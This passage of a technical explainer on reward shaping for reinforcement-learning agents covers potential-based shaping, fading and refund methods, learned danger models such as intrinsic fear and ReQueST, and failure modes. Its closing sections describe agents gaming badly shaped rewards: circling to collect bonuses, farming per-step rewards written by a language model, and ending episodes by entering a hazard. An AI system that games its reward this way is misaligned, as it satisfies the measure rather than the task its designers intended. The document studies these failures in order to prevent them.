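F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The shaping rewards from state s onwards now add up to −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions and so can change which one looks best. To recover the optimal policy, the agent has to choose the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a), where Q is the value it has learned from the shaped reward.

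Without this correction, a potential meant to discourage an action can encourage it. In the two-route example with P = 30, the short route returns about 11.27 on average and the long route 12. Suppose the designer tries to discourage the first step towards A by giving it a potential of −10, and gives every other action 0. The formula then gives the robot an extra reward of 10 for taking that step, so its learned value for the short route is 21.27 and it walks past the pit. Adding the potential back to the learned value gives 11.27, so the robot takes the long route.

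The correction also makes the warning work from the first trip. If all learned values start at zero, the robot ranks the step towards A at −10 before it has tried anything, just as if its estimate for that step had started at −10.

### Turning any penalty into a potential

Designers often find it easier to write a penalty than a potential. Differences of potentials can also lose information. If the designer gives a potential of −1 to both stepping onward from A and stepping onward from B, the shaping reward for moving from A to B is zero.

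In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way to convert any extra reward X(s, a) automatically. While the agent learns its main task, it also learns a second set of action values, Φ, from the reward −X. Once these values have settled, they satisfy on average

Φ(s, a) = −X(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = X(s, a). An agent that uses Φ as its potential therefore receives X on average, as the designer intended.

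The researchers also claimed that the conversion preserves the optimal policy. They argued that the shaping rewards add up to −Φ₀(s, a), where Φ₀ is the potential at the start of training. If Φ₀ is zero for every action, no correction is needed.

A test of the method used a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and an extra reward of 1 for every move right or down. Agents that directly received this reward got worse over time, because they learned to go round in loops to collect it. Agents with the converted reward learned faster than agents with no extra reward.

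### The flaw

The two claims about the conversion contradict each other. If the agent ends up receiving X on every step, it is solving the task with X added directly to the reward, which can change the optimal policy.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, located the mistake in the sum. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s at time t. The shaping rewards from then on are

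[γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a)] + γ[γΦₜ₊₂(s″, a″) − Φₜ₊₁(s′, a′)] + …

All the shaping terms cancel except −Φₜ(s, a), so the learned value is the true value minus the current potential, not the initial one. Starting Φ at zero removes the bias only for the first action of training. After that, the agent has to add Φₜ(s, a) back when it chooses an action.

In the two-route example with P = 10, the short route is optimal, with a return of 13.22 against 12 for the long route. If X is −1 for each step from A or B, the second set of values settles at 1.95 for the first step towards A and 0 for the first step along the long route. The learned value of the short route is then 13.22 − 1.95 = 11.27, so the robot takes the long route. The direct penalty makes the same change.

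Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw on a 2-by-2 grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and bad advice that gave 1 for moving away from it. Agents using the 2015 method never learned the shortest path, even with more exploration, but agents that added back Φₜ did. The original experiments did not reveal the problem because they used only good advice.

With the corrected method, agents given good advice learned more slowly than agents given none. The researchers explain that positive advice makes Φ more and more negative. The agent adds back the latest Φ, which is lower than the values that shaped its earlier rewards, so the correction discourages the recommended actions. By the same reasoning, a penalty would make Φ rise, and the correction would temporarily encourage the dangerous actions.

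### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler alternative called policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent learns its main values Q from the true reward alone, and learns Φ separately from −X as before. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the advice has no effect, so the agent can find the optimal policy if enough training remains.

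On the 2-by-2 grid, PIES agents learned the shortest path when the advice was bad, and when it was good, they learned slightly faster than unadvised agents. The gains were larger on the 20-by-20 grid and on a pole-balancing task. However, the researchers tuned C separately for each kind of advice. The best value was 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so a designer who does not know how good the advice is cannot choose C this way in advance.

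Fading has another drawback for undesired states. If the warning keeps the robot away from the pit, the robot learns little about what happens there, so it may fall in for the first time after the warning has faded.

### Paying the penalty back

Some shaping rewards depend on the agent's history, such as a penalty for the total time a robot has spent near a heat source. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a potential can depend on the whole sequence of states so far. Their potential rose each time the agent reached another subgoal on a list that people had supplied. A designer could also lower the potential after each near miss. The optimal policy stays the same because the agent's next action cannot change its history.

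Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, start from a history-dependent reward instead of a potential. They designed their method for intrinsic motivation, which means rewards for exploring, such as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent receives the extra reward Fₙ as usual on every step except the last. On the last step, it receives

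−(F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ)

where N is the number of steps in the episode. This cancels everything it received earlier, after discounting. The method requires that episodes end and that no extra reward depends on actions the agent takes later. It therefore excludes rewards for "empowerment", which measure how much influence the agent's future actions could have.

When the extra reward is a penalty, the final step gives back what the agent lost earlier in the episode. If the two-route robot loses 1 for each step from A or B, it gets 2 back when it reaches the goal. If it slips from B, it gets back the 1 it lost at A as it falls. This could make the pit attractive early in training, like the potentials that reward an agent for ending an episode. The researchers describe the reverse problem with exploration bonuses, where a large deduction at the end makes late states look bad.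 They subtract the average extra reward from each step before the last, so that the final correction is close to zero on average.

This adjustment affected the results of their experiments. In one, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and received a bonus for visiting less familiar positions. The table shows the results at the bonus setting that changed the optimal policy most often.

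| Extra reward | Training steps to converge | Average steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not converge | 635 |
| Bonus added directly | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Bonus paid back | Did not converge | 635 |
| Bonus paid back, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

With a smaller bonus and a lower discount factor, the direct bonus converged slightly sooner than the adjusted version (1.46 million steps versus 1.67 million). On a cliff-walking task, a novelty bonus distracted agents so much that they never reached the goal, while agents with the adjusted version did as well as agents with no bonus. With a much longer cliff, agents didn't learn to cross reliably under any method.

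Long episodes cause a more serious problem. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a penalty of 1 takes a reward of about 2.7 after 100 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000 steps. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the method so that the designer can choose when to cancel each shaping reward. One option is to cancel it after a fixed delay of D steps. The reward that cancels a penalty of 1 is then at most 1/γ^D. But a shorter delay gives the agent less time to respond to the penalty, and with D = 0 there is no shaping.

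### Changing the penalty only where it misleads

Potential differences and refunds both cancel every shaping reward, including those that agree with the true reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADOPS, a method that adjusts a shaping reward only when it would change which action is best.

The agent keeps separate estimates for the true reward (E) and the shaping reward (I). V is the expected return from the current state under the agent's policy, and Q is the expected return after a particular action. Let

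Δ = (V_E + V_I) − (Q_E + Q_I)

The adjustment to the shaping reward is then

- min(0, Δ − ε) if Q_E < V_E, where ε is a tiny positive number
- max(0, Δ) if Q_E ≥ V_E

The adjustment lowers the reward of any action that shaping makes look better than the policy but that is worse under the true reward, until it looks worse again, and raises the reward of any action that shaping makes look worse but that is at least as good under the true reward.

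Suppose the two-route robot receives a direct penalty of 1 for each step from A or B, and its estimates are correct. With P = 10, the short route is optimal, but the penalty lowers its value to 11.27, below the long route's 12. The method therefore subtracts slightly more than 0.73 from the reward for the first step of the long route. With P = 30, the long route is already optimal and the penalty only makes the short route look worse, so the method changes nothing and the penalty stays permanently.

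Unlike the refund methods, ADOPS does not require episodes to end, and its shaping reward may depend on later actions. The proof assumes that value estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy if changing one action in one state would clearly improve it.

Forbes and colleagues compared these methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game where points are so rare that agents usually need an exploration bonus to score at all.

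- Paying the bonus back at the end of each episode produced no points, because the final deductions became enormous. The researchers ran this version only once.
- Paying it back after one step, the best delay they found, did worse than leaving the bonus unchanged.
- PIES did well at first, but its scores collapsed as the bonus faded out halfway through training.
- All the versions of ADOPS scored higher than the unchanged bonus. The difference was statistically significant only for a version that phased in the adjustment during training, when value estimates are more reliable (p = 0.038, 20 runs).

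These results are about rewards that encourage exploration. Because a penalty around an undesired state discourages exploration, these results do not show how well the method would preserve the penalty's effect as a warning.

### Potentials from a vision-language model

A designer can also have another AI system supply the potential. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, compares pairs of images from the agent's training. It gets a short description of the goal and picks the image that shows more progress. A neural network then learns a score r(s) for each state, such that the probability of preferring state 1 to state 2 is

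e^(r(s₁)) / (e^(r(s₁)) + e^(r(s₂)))

The potential is 0.9/(1 + e^(−r(s))), or zero in terminal states. It is always less than 1, the reward for reaching the goal, so the step that reaches the goal still has a positive total reward. As new comparisons come in, the program updates the potential and recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer.

The researchers used small models, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, on seven simulated robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button and opening a microwave. The models' accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same side. In the four tabletop tasks, the 16-billion-parameter model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, regardless of the images' order.

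Even so, the potentials sped up learning on all seven tasks compared with the sparse reward alone, though only slightly on the two tasks where the model's accuracy was no better than chance. Adding the learned score directly to the reward, rather than using it as a potential, interfered with learning on three of the five main tasks. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the model with artificial labels of known accuracy and found clear gains starting at about 60% accuracy. When every label was wrong, agents learned more slowly at first but still learned the task.

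The researchers tested this design only for progress towards a goal, but it could also work for danger if the model picked the more dangerous image of each pair. Wrong answers would then lengthen training and perhaps cause extra accidents.

### Which form to use

All of these methods aim to preserve the optimal policy, so the table assumes that the true reward is already right.

| Danger signal | Suitable form | Main condition |
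|---|---|---|
| Fixed places | Φ(s) | Potential is zero when the episode ends |
| Moving hazard that the agent observes | Φ(s), with the hazard's position in the state | Same as for fixed places |
| Moving hazard outside the state, or a map that the designer revises | Φ(s, t) | Each visit uses the potential from the time of arrival |
| Learned during training | Φ(s, t) from a learned model | The program recomputes stored shaping rewards after each update |
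| Tied to actions, with a known potential | Φ(s, a) | The agent adds Φ(s, a) back when it chooses |
| Tied to actions, written as a penalty | PIES | The advice reaches zero with enough training left |
| Tied to actions, where a correct warning should last | ADOPS | Separate and accurate value estimates for true and shaping rewards |
| Dependent on history, written as a penalty | Refund at the end or after a delay | Short episodes or a short delay, and no dependence on later actions |

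## Learning where the danger lies from experience

Most of the methods so far need someone to supply the danger signal as a distance, a penalty or a potential, but an agent can also learn it from its own disasters. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues first proposed a method for this in 2016 and describe it in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018). They designed it because neural networks tend to forget disasters that have stopped happening. The agent trains a second network to predict disasters and subtracts the prediction from its reward.

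### How a network forgets a disaster

Basic Q-learning keeps a table with a separate entry for each action in each state. If the two-route robot stops going near the pit, the entries for A and B stay as they are. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network, so training on one state also shifts the estimates for others. The estimate for a dangerous state stays low only if the network keeps training on examples of the danger.

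A successful agent produces few such examples. A DQN usually trains on a replay buffer of recent moves, where new moves replace old ones. Suppose the robot has learned to take the long route, tries the short one at random on 1% of trips, and has a buffer of 10,000 moves. The buffer then covers about 1,250 trips and contains 1.2 falls on average. About 30% of the time it contains none. Every crossing in the buffer is then a success, so training pushes the estimate for the short route up towards 16. Once the estimate passes 12, the robot goes back to the short route, eventually falls, and has to learn to avoid it again.

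A larger penalty does not stop the agent from forgetting the danger, because the penalty leaves the replay buffer along with the fall. Keeping every past move in the buffer only slows the forgetting, since disasters become an ever smaller share of the examples.

Algorithms newer than DQN also forget. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on four parking layouts in turn, for 500,000 steps each. Two of their three algorithms lost the first skill as soon as the layout changed. The third, SAC, had a buffer of a million moves and kept the skill until about step 1,250,000, when half of the moves from the first layout had dropped out. When the researchers mixed the layouts during training, the agents did about as well on each as agents trained on that layout alone, so the networks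 were large enough to hold all the skills. In this study, new examples of the first layout stopped because the researchers changed the task, whereas an agent that learns to avoid a disaster stops producing examples of it through its own behavior.

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that in Q-learning, small buffers led to heavy and unstable forgetting, but intermediate sizes worked best overall, so a bigger buffer is not always better.

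### The fear model

To use intrinsic fear, the designer only has to recognize a disaster after it has happened and choose a fear radius k, the number of steps before a disaster that count as dangerous. When a disaster occurs, the program puts the last k states of the episode in a danger buffer, or all of them if the episode was shorter than k steps. States that are not followed by a disaster within k steps go in a safe buffer.

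After each step, the program trains a classifier F on equal numbers of states from the danger buffer, labeled 1, and the safe buffer, labeled 0. F is a separate network with the same structure as the DQN, apart from its output. Because disasters are rare, the program can keep every danger state. These states make up half of the classifier's examples even if the last disaster was long ago, so the classifier does not forget them.

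The DQN learns as usual, except that the program subtracts the predicted danger of the next state s′ from the value it learns towards:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

If s′ is a disaster that ends the episode, the target is r − λ. The method therefore combines a terminal penalty of λ with a learned direct penalty on the states leading up to it. The weight λ starts at zero and rises steadily to its full value over a set number of steps, because the researchers found that this made training with large weights more stable.

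Lipton and colleagues describe F as the probability of a disaster within k steps, but training on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states makes its estimates too high. If 1% of the states an agent visits lead to disaster within k steps, a state with a 10% risk gets a score of about 0.92, and a state with the average risk of 1% gets 0.5. Riskier states still get higher scores, and so larger penalties. But if the designer sets λ to the loss from one disaster, the penalties will not match the true expected loss.

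### What the fear can cost

Intrinsic fear is a direct penalty, so it can change which policy is optimal. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. They assume that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that F is accurate, so that it is zero outside the danger zone and at most 1 inside it. Let η(π) be the average true reward per step under a policy π, and η_F(π) the average after subtracting the fear penalty. Let π\* be an optimal policy for the true reward, and suppose it spends at most a share ε of its steps in the danger zone. If π̃ is an optimal policy with the penalty, then

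η(π̃) ≥ η(π\*) − λε

The proof is a chain of three inequalities:

η(π̃) ≥ η_F(π̃) ≥ η_F(π\*) ≥ η(π\*) − λε

The first holds because the penalty never raises the reward. The second holds because π̃ is optimal when the penalty is included. The third holds because the penalty is at most λ per step in the danger zone, and π\* spends at most a fraction ε of its steps there. If π\* never enters the zone, ε is zero and the penalty causes no loss of reward. This is the same condition under which a direct penalty is harmless.

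With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.005 per step. With λ = 40, which the researchers used in one experiment, the same ε allows a loss of up to 0.4 per step. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1 per step, so at λ = 40 the bound guarantees nothing once ε reaches 1/40.

The bound also limits lost reward, not the number of disasters. If F is exactly 1 throughout the danger zone, the same inequalities imply that π̃ spends no larger share of its steps there than π\* does. But with ε = 0.01, that still allows a disaster every 100 steps. The theorem applies only to fully trained policies, so it does not limit disasters during training.

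A second theorem bounds the loss caused by errors in the classifier. The bound is proportional to λV/N, where N is the number of training examples and V is the classifier's VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern it can fit. The constant in the proof is 3,200, so with λ = 40 and V = 1,000, the agent would need more than 100 million examples before the bound fell below 1. The theorem describes what happens in the long run, but its bound is too loose to help a designer decide when a classifier is good enough.

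### Tests on toy problems and Atari games

Adventure Seeker is a game designed to provoke forgetting. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and moves up or down by 0.01 per step, with random noise of similar size. The reward at each step equals the position, but going past either end is a fatal fall. A good policy goes down when above a certain height and up when below it. The plain DQN learned a good policy quickly, but with more training it switched to always going up, and so kept falling off the top. With a radius of 5 and a λ of 40, phased in over 1,000 steps, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs of the game.

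The theorem does not guarantee that these agents earned a good reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rough calculation suggests that the best policy turns back at a height of about 0.955, roughly where the danger zone begins. The player would therefore spend about half of its steps inside the zone, far more than 1/40. The actual loss from the fear should still be small, because the player can turn back slightly lower and lose only a few hundredths of reward per step.

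In the Cart-Pole balancing task, the plain DQN kept failing at a constant rate, while agents with intrinsic fear and a fear radius of 20 did far better. The researchers also tried training a DQN more often on remembered disasters, without a fear model, but this did not help. They concluded that the agent needs to learn about the states leading up to a disaster as well as the disaster itself. However, intrinsic fear also adds a terminal penalty of λ, and the comparisons do not separate its effect from that of the slope of penalties before the disaster.

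The researchers then tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games with a radius of 5 and a λ of 0.5, counting every lost life as a disaster. In Asteroids, the agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than the plain DQN and lost fewer lives. In Freeway, where a chicken scores only by crossing a busy road, the plain DQN scored no points in several thousand episodes, while the agents with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. That gain probably had little to do with forgetting, since the DQN had not learned to play. Unlike the score, the fear penalty gave the agent feedback whenever a car hit the chicken.

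In Seaquest, where a diver shoots fish and has to surface for air, reward rose but the agents lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned to earn more points by sacrificing lives. If so, a λ of 0.5 was below the penalty threshold for that game, and even a perfect memory of the danger would not have changed the agents' choice.

### How far ahead the warning should reach

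The first trials in Cart-Pole used a shorter radius, and the results varied widely. Some agents survived for millions of steps, while others failed many times. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a score above zero only for the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. In the good runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished mild danger from certain failure.

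This seems to conflict with the rule from *Safe Value Functions* that negative rewards are harmless outside the viability kernel but inside it can raise the terminal penalty needed. By that rule, a radius of 5 is the safer choice in Cart-Pole, and a radius of 20 is risky because it includes states from which the agent can still recover.

The two results are about different problems. The theory compares exact values, in which a penalty has already spread back to the last state where the agent could have escaped. A network in training has to spread the penalty back through its value estimates, and may forget it before it reaches that state. Penalizing the agent five steps before failure, instead of at failure, helps little if its last chance to recover was ten steps before. A designer who wants to warn the agent in time therefore has to penalize some states inside the kernel and risk changing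 the optimal policy.

One way to reduce this risk is to use −λF as a potential and put the penalty for the disaster itself in the true reward. The width of the danger zone then can't change the optimal policy, as long as the program recomputes stored shaping rewards when F changes. Lipton and colleagues did not test this version.

The radius needs to be slightly longer than the time between the last chance to escape and the disaster. The robot in the earlier braking example needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. If it makes 10 decisions per second, it has to start braking 10 steps before it would hit the wall. At 0.5 metres per second, it can wait until 2.5 steps before impact. A radius of 12 gives two steps' notice at the higher speed and more than nine at the lower one. Counting in steps accounts for speed to some extent, but the designer still has to choose the radius for the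 hardest case.

A radius that is too long makes the warning useless. In Adventure Seeker, a player can reach one end of the hill or the other within about 50 steps from anywhere, so with a radius of 50 even the middle could count as dangerous.

The labels also depend on how the agent was behaving when it failed. If an agent early in training drives slowly into a wall, its last k states go into the danger buffer, even though it could have stopped in most of them. The buffer keeps old examples to prevent forgetting, so these states stay there even after the agent has learned to brake. Later safe visits to the same places lower their scores but never remove the old examples.

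### Learning about danger without visiting it

Intrinsic fear reduces repeated disasters, but the agent needs some disasters to train the fear model. In 2019, researchers at Berkeley and DeepMind proposed having a person judge imagined behavior instead. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, called the method ReQueST. It first trains a model of the environment that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then uses this model to generate imagined trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A group of neural networks learns to predict the labels, and the reward for a step is

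p(good) × R_good + p(neutral) × R_neutral + p(unsafe) × R_unsafe

where each p is the predicted probability of a label and each R is a fixed reward. If the prediction changes gradually near an unsafe region, the reward slopes down towards it.

ReQueST searches for four kinds of trajectory, each useful for a different reason:

- Trajectories on which the networks disagree most, because the person's answer is likely to change the predictions.
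- Trajectories with the highest predicted reward, which can expose bad behavior that the reward model wrongly favors.
- Trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of unsafe states.
- Trajectories unlike any that the person has already labelled.

Once the person is satisfied with the predictions, an agent uses the environment model to plan actions with a high predicted reward.

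Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users. In one task, the agent had to reach a goal on a flat map while avoiding a trap in the opposite corner. During training it started near the goal, so agents that learned only from real trajectories rarely came near the trap. During testing it started near the trap. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The methods that used real trajectories recognized none, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

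The test, which the researchers intended as a basic check, favored ReQueST because its questions could cover any point on the map, including points the agent could not easily reach. ReQueST also did better than the other methods in an image-based car-racing game, where its questions had to be physically possible. But ReQueST learned its environment model from random exploration, which can itself enter unsafe states. The researchers note that the same model can serve many later tasks, and that designers could train it on safe demonstrations instead. In their summary *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, Leike and Reddy (2019) add that such models are hard to learn for visual environments with complex dynamics.

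*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people in a more complex environment. The agent had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform to provide data for the environment model. Instead of choosing labels, contractors watched imagined clips and drew a curve of the reward at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and was negative near the edge, so the contractors were in effect drawing a negative reward gradient by hand. This feedback took only 10 hours.

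Training with ReQueST caused between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than training with a standard algorithm, and the contractors caused all of them by mistake while exploring. Removing the trajectories that contained falls made no significant difference to the agent's safety. An agent trained with the standard algorithm, which received −1 for each fall, fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. It eventually collected all three apples, while the ReQueST agent collected two on average. When the penalty was raised to 5 or 10, the standard algorithm failed to learn the task.

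ReQueST depends partly on there being states that are nearly unsafe. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where opening the gripper turns a safe state into a disaster almost instantly. They suggest that practice with plastic cups might help. ReQueST also requires that people be able to recognize the danger.

### Recent danger models

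Recent work has tried to teach agents about danger with fewer disasters. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) show the agent a few short image sequences that lead to death. A memory network compares the agent's recent images with these examples and gives a negative reward when they are similar. In a simulated walk along a pavement, where stepping into the road ended the episode without a penalty, the agent learned to avoid the road. Changing the threshold for the fear response also made the agent overcautious, which the researchers compare to anxiety disorders.

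Other methods learn from recordings, so the agent does not have to explore. *OSIL* (2026) trains a cost model on recorded trajectories marked as non-preferred and uses it to estimate the long-term cost of each action. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers recordings that contain no violations. Some of the recorded states can still be doomed, for example if an operator stopped a robot just before it hit something. A method that treats every recorded state as safe would misjudge these.

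Their system, PROCO, gives a language model a written description of the safety rule and has it write a cost function stricter than the rule. The researchers check this function against the safe recordings and up to 100 unsafe examples. PROCO then simulates what could happen after each recorded state and learns which states lead to violations. Another reason to mark states near a violation as unsafe is that PROCO then has to simulate fewer steps, so errors in the simulation have less time to build up.

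The researchers added PROCO to three existing methods and tested them on 17 simulated tasks. A cost of 1 or less counted as safe.

| Method | Average cost without PROCO | Average cost with PROCO | Average reward without PROCO | Average reward with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

PROCO worked best when added to FISOR, where it raised the number of tasks completed safely from 0 to 15 out of 17. But its caution also cut the reward of every method by at least half.

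A danger model trained from scratch also offers little protection early in training. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model for a simulated robot in a maze identified 20–30% of the hazardous states after 30,000 steps and needed about 500,000 steps to become competent.

Some systems act on the prediction instead of adding it to the reward. In *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a learned model predicts whether the robot's next few actions will cause a failure, and a separate recovery policy takes over if the risk is too high. On three tasks with a real robot arm, this reduced failures during training by 73.1% on average. The model needs examples of failure, which a person can supply by steering the robot into failures on purpose. Collecting these along with demonstrations of the task and of recovery took 30 to 60 minutes per task.

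Other methods turn the prediction into a penalty. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) uses a vision-language model to predict the type and outcome of a robot's failures. It filters predictions by confidence, guards against penalizing the same failure twice, and limits the size of each penalty.

In *FIERCE*, Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026) combine a learned failure penalty with a potential that measures progress. They state that the penalty deliberately changes the objective, and they do not claim policy invariance for the whole reward. Their failure score estimates the risk of an action if the robot then continues with its current policy, so they retrain the failure model on recent attempts as the policy improves. Without retraining, failures from early in training could make states look dangerous long after the robot had learned to handle them.

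They tested the method on a real robot arm that had 300 practice attempts at each of two tasks.

| Version | Success at inserting a peg | Success at stacking a cup |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91% | 93% |
| Model not updated during practice | 83% | 89% |
| No failure penalty | 82% | 88% |
| Failure model ignores the proposed action | 78% | 84% |

The method did barely better without updates than with no failure penalty. It did worse with a model that ignored the robot's proposed action, though Tan and colleagues could not identify the cause. They trained each version only once per task, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

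## Behaviour that a badly shaped penalty produces

An agent can respond to a penalty around an undesired state in ways the designer did not want, such as refusing to work or entering the state on purpose to stop the penalties. Flawed rewards are common. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues) found near-universal flaws in the driving rewards it checked.

### Going in circles

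In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

A bicycle that is rewarded for approaching a distant goal but not penalised for moving away can collect reward indefinitely by riding in circles. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets 60 metres closer to the goal during half of each lap and moves the same distance away during the other half. After 17 laps it has earned as much for approaching as it would have by riding to a goal a kilometre away. Ng, Harada and Russell traced well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that are not differences in potential between states.

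The equivalent mistake around a hazard is to reward an agent for retreating but not penalise it for approaching. Suppose P is 10 in the two-route example, and the robot earns an extra 4 whenever it moves from B to C, away from the pit. If it can also step back from C to B, then on average each round trip loses it 2 for the steps and 0.5 for falls (0.05 × 10) and earns it 3.8 from the bonus (0.95 × 4), a net gain of 1.3. The robot slips once in 20 round trips on average, so the best policy is to step back and forth beside the pit until it falls in, which earns an expected total of 26, compared with 19 for going from C to the goal.

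In training, this failure appears as a shaped return that keeps rising while the success rate stays low. The fix is to penalise the agent for moving toward the undesired state by as much as it is rewarded for moving away, which makes the shaping reward a potential difference. Shaping rewards that are never positive also avoid the problem, because the agent cannot gain any reward from them by moving in a loop.

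### Bonuses that favor longer episodes

Language models make a similar mistake when they write rewards. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a language model read a task description and wrote a reward function in Python, and an agent then trained on it with the PPO algorithm. In one task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles. It collected a high reward but completed the task only about 5% of the time.

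The discount factor was 0.99, so an agent that walked forward forever would collect a discounted total of 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. Finishing ends the bonus, so it is not worthwhile if its reward is less than 2. Walking in circles earns somewhat less, because turns don't count as steps forward. According to the study, bonuses paid at every step can favor longer trajectories in any task that ends.

The researchers also had the language model revise its functions up to three times after short training runs. The table shows average success rates over ten runs.

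| Task | No shaping | First attempt | Revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door (DoorKey-8×8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor (KeyCorridor) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Goal beyond lava (LavaGap) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms (FourRooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped most where agents without it almost never succeeded. The lava task was the only one of the four with a hazard. Every kind of shaping lowered the average success rate there, and the language model's first attempts lowered it most. The study does not explain why.

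Between revisions, a program warned the language model if the average shaped return was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. The warning catches circling, but it also raises false alarms when an agent is making useful progress but has not yet started to succeed. In a small test with three runs per version, removing the warning raised success on the corridor task from 71% to 100%.

A fixed list of common mistakes was nearly as useful as warnings about the particular function. With the list and the training results but no specific warnings, success was 87.6% on the key-and-door task and 70.7% on the corridor task. With the results alone, it was 68.6% and 11.5%. When the researchers also gave the full instructions for the first attempt, revision had no statistically significant benefit in any of six comparisons after correction for multiple tests. It therefore makes sense to warn the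 language model about per-step bonuses before it writes anything. A designer who wants to reward progress can also prevent farming by rewarding each milestone only once.

### Ending the episode to stop the penalties

Per-step penalties can make an agent end the episode as soon as possible, even by entering the undesired state. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* describes a famous example, a Chinese research team's simulated wolf. The wolf received a reward of 10 for catching a sheep, −1 for hitting a rock, which killed it, and −0.1 for every second that passed. During the first 20,000 rounds of training, it got worse at catching sheep and learned to run into the rock.

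A wolf that chases sheep for 30 seconds without a catch loses 3, while one that hits a rock immediately loses only 1. Even if every hunt takes the full 30 seconds, hunting is better once the wolf succeeds more than 20% of the time. But an untrained wolf rarely succeeds, and it gets no practice at hunting if it kills itself first. One of the designers blamed too little training, and the wolf did learn to hunt when it was trained for longer.

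In other cases more training makes the problem worse, because dying is optimal. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves this for an idealized agent that knows its environment and receives a reward of 0 forever after it dies. If all other rewards are negative, the agent will take an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available. If they are non-negative, it avoids such actions. Subtracting 1.1 from rewards between 0 and 1 therefore turns an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it, even though the ranking of all other rewards stays the same.

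Suppose a robot patrols forever beside a pit and loses 0.2 per step for being close to it. With γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties add up to 0.2/0.01 = 20. If the robot earns nothing for patrolling and the penalty for a fall is 10, the best policy is to jump in.

Signs of this problem are shorter episodes and more frequent undesired endings as the return improves. One fix is to make the terminal penalty larger than the total per-step penalty that the agent could escape by failing, which here means above 20. Another is to keep penalising the agent on every step after a failure, as Thomas and colleagues do, so that failing doesn't stop the penalties. Defining the penalty as a potential difference also works, because it doesn't build up while the robot stays in one place. Adding a constant to make every reward positive removes the incentive to fail early, but it may give the agent an incentive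 to delay finishing.

### Refusing the task

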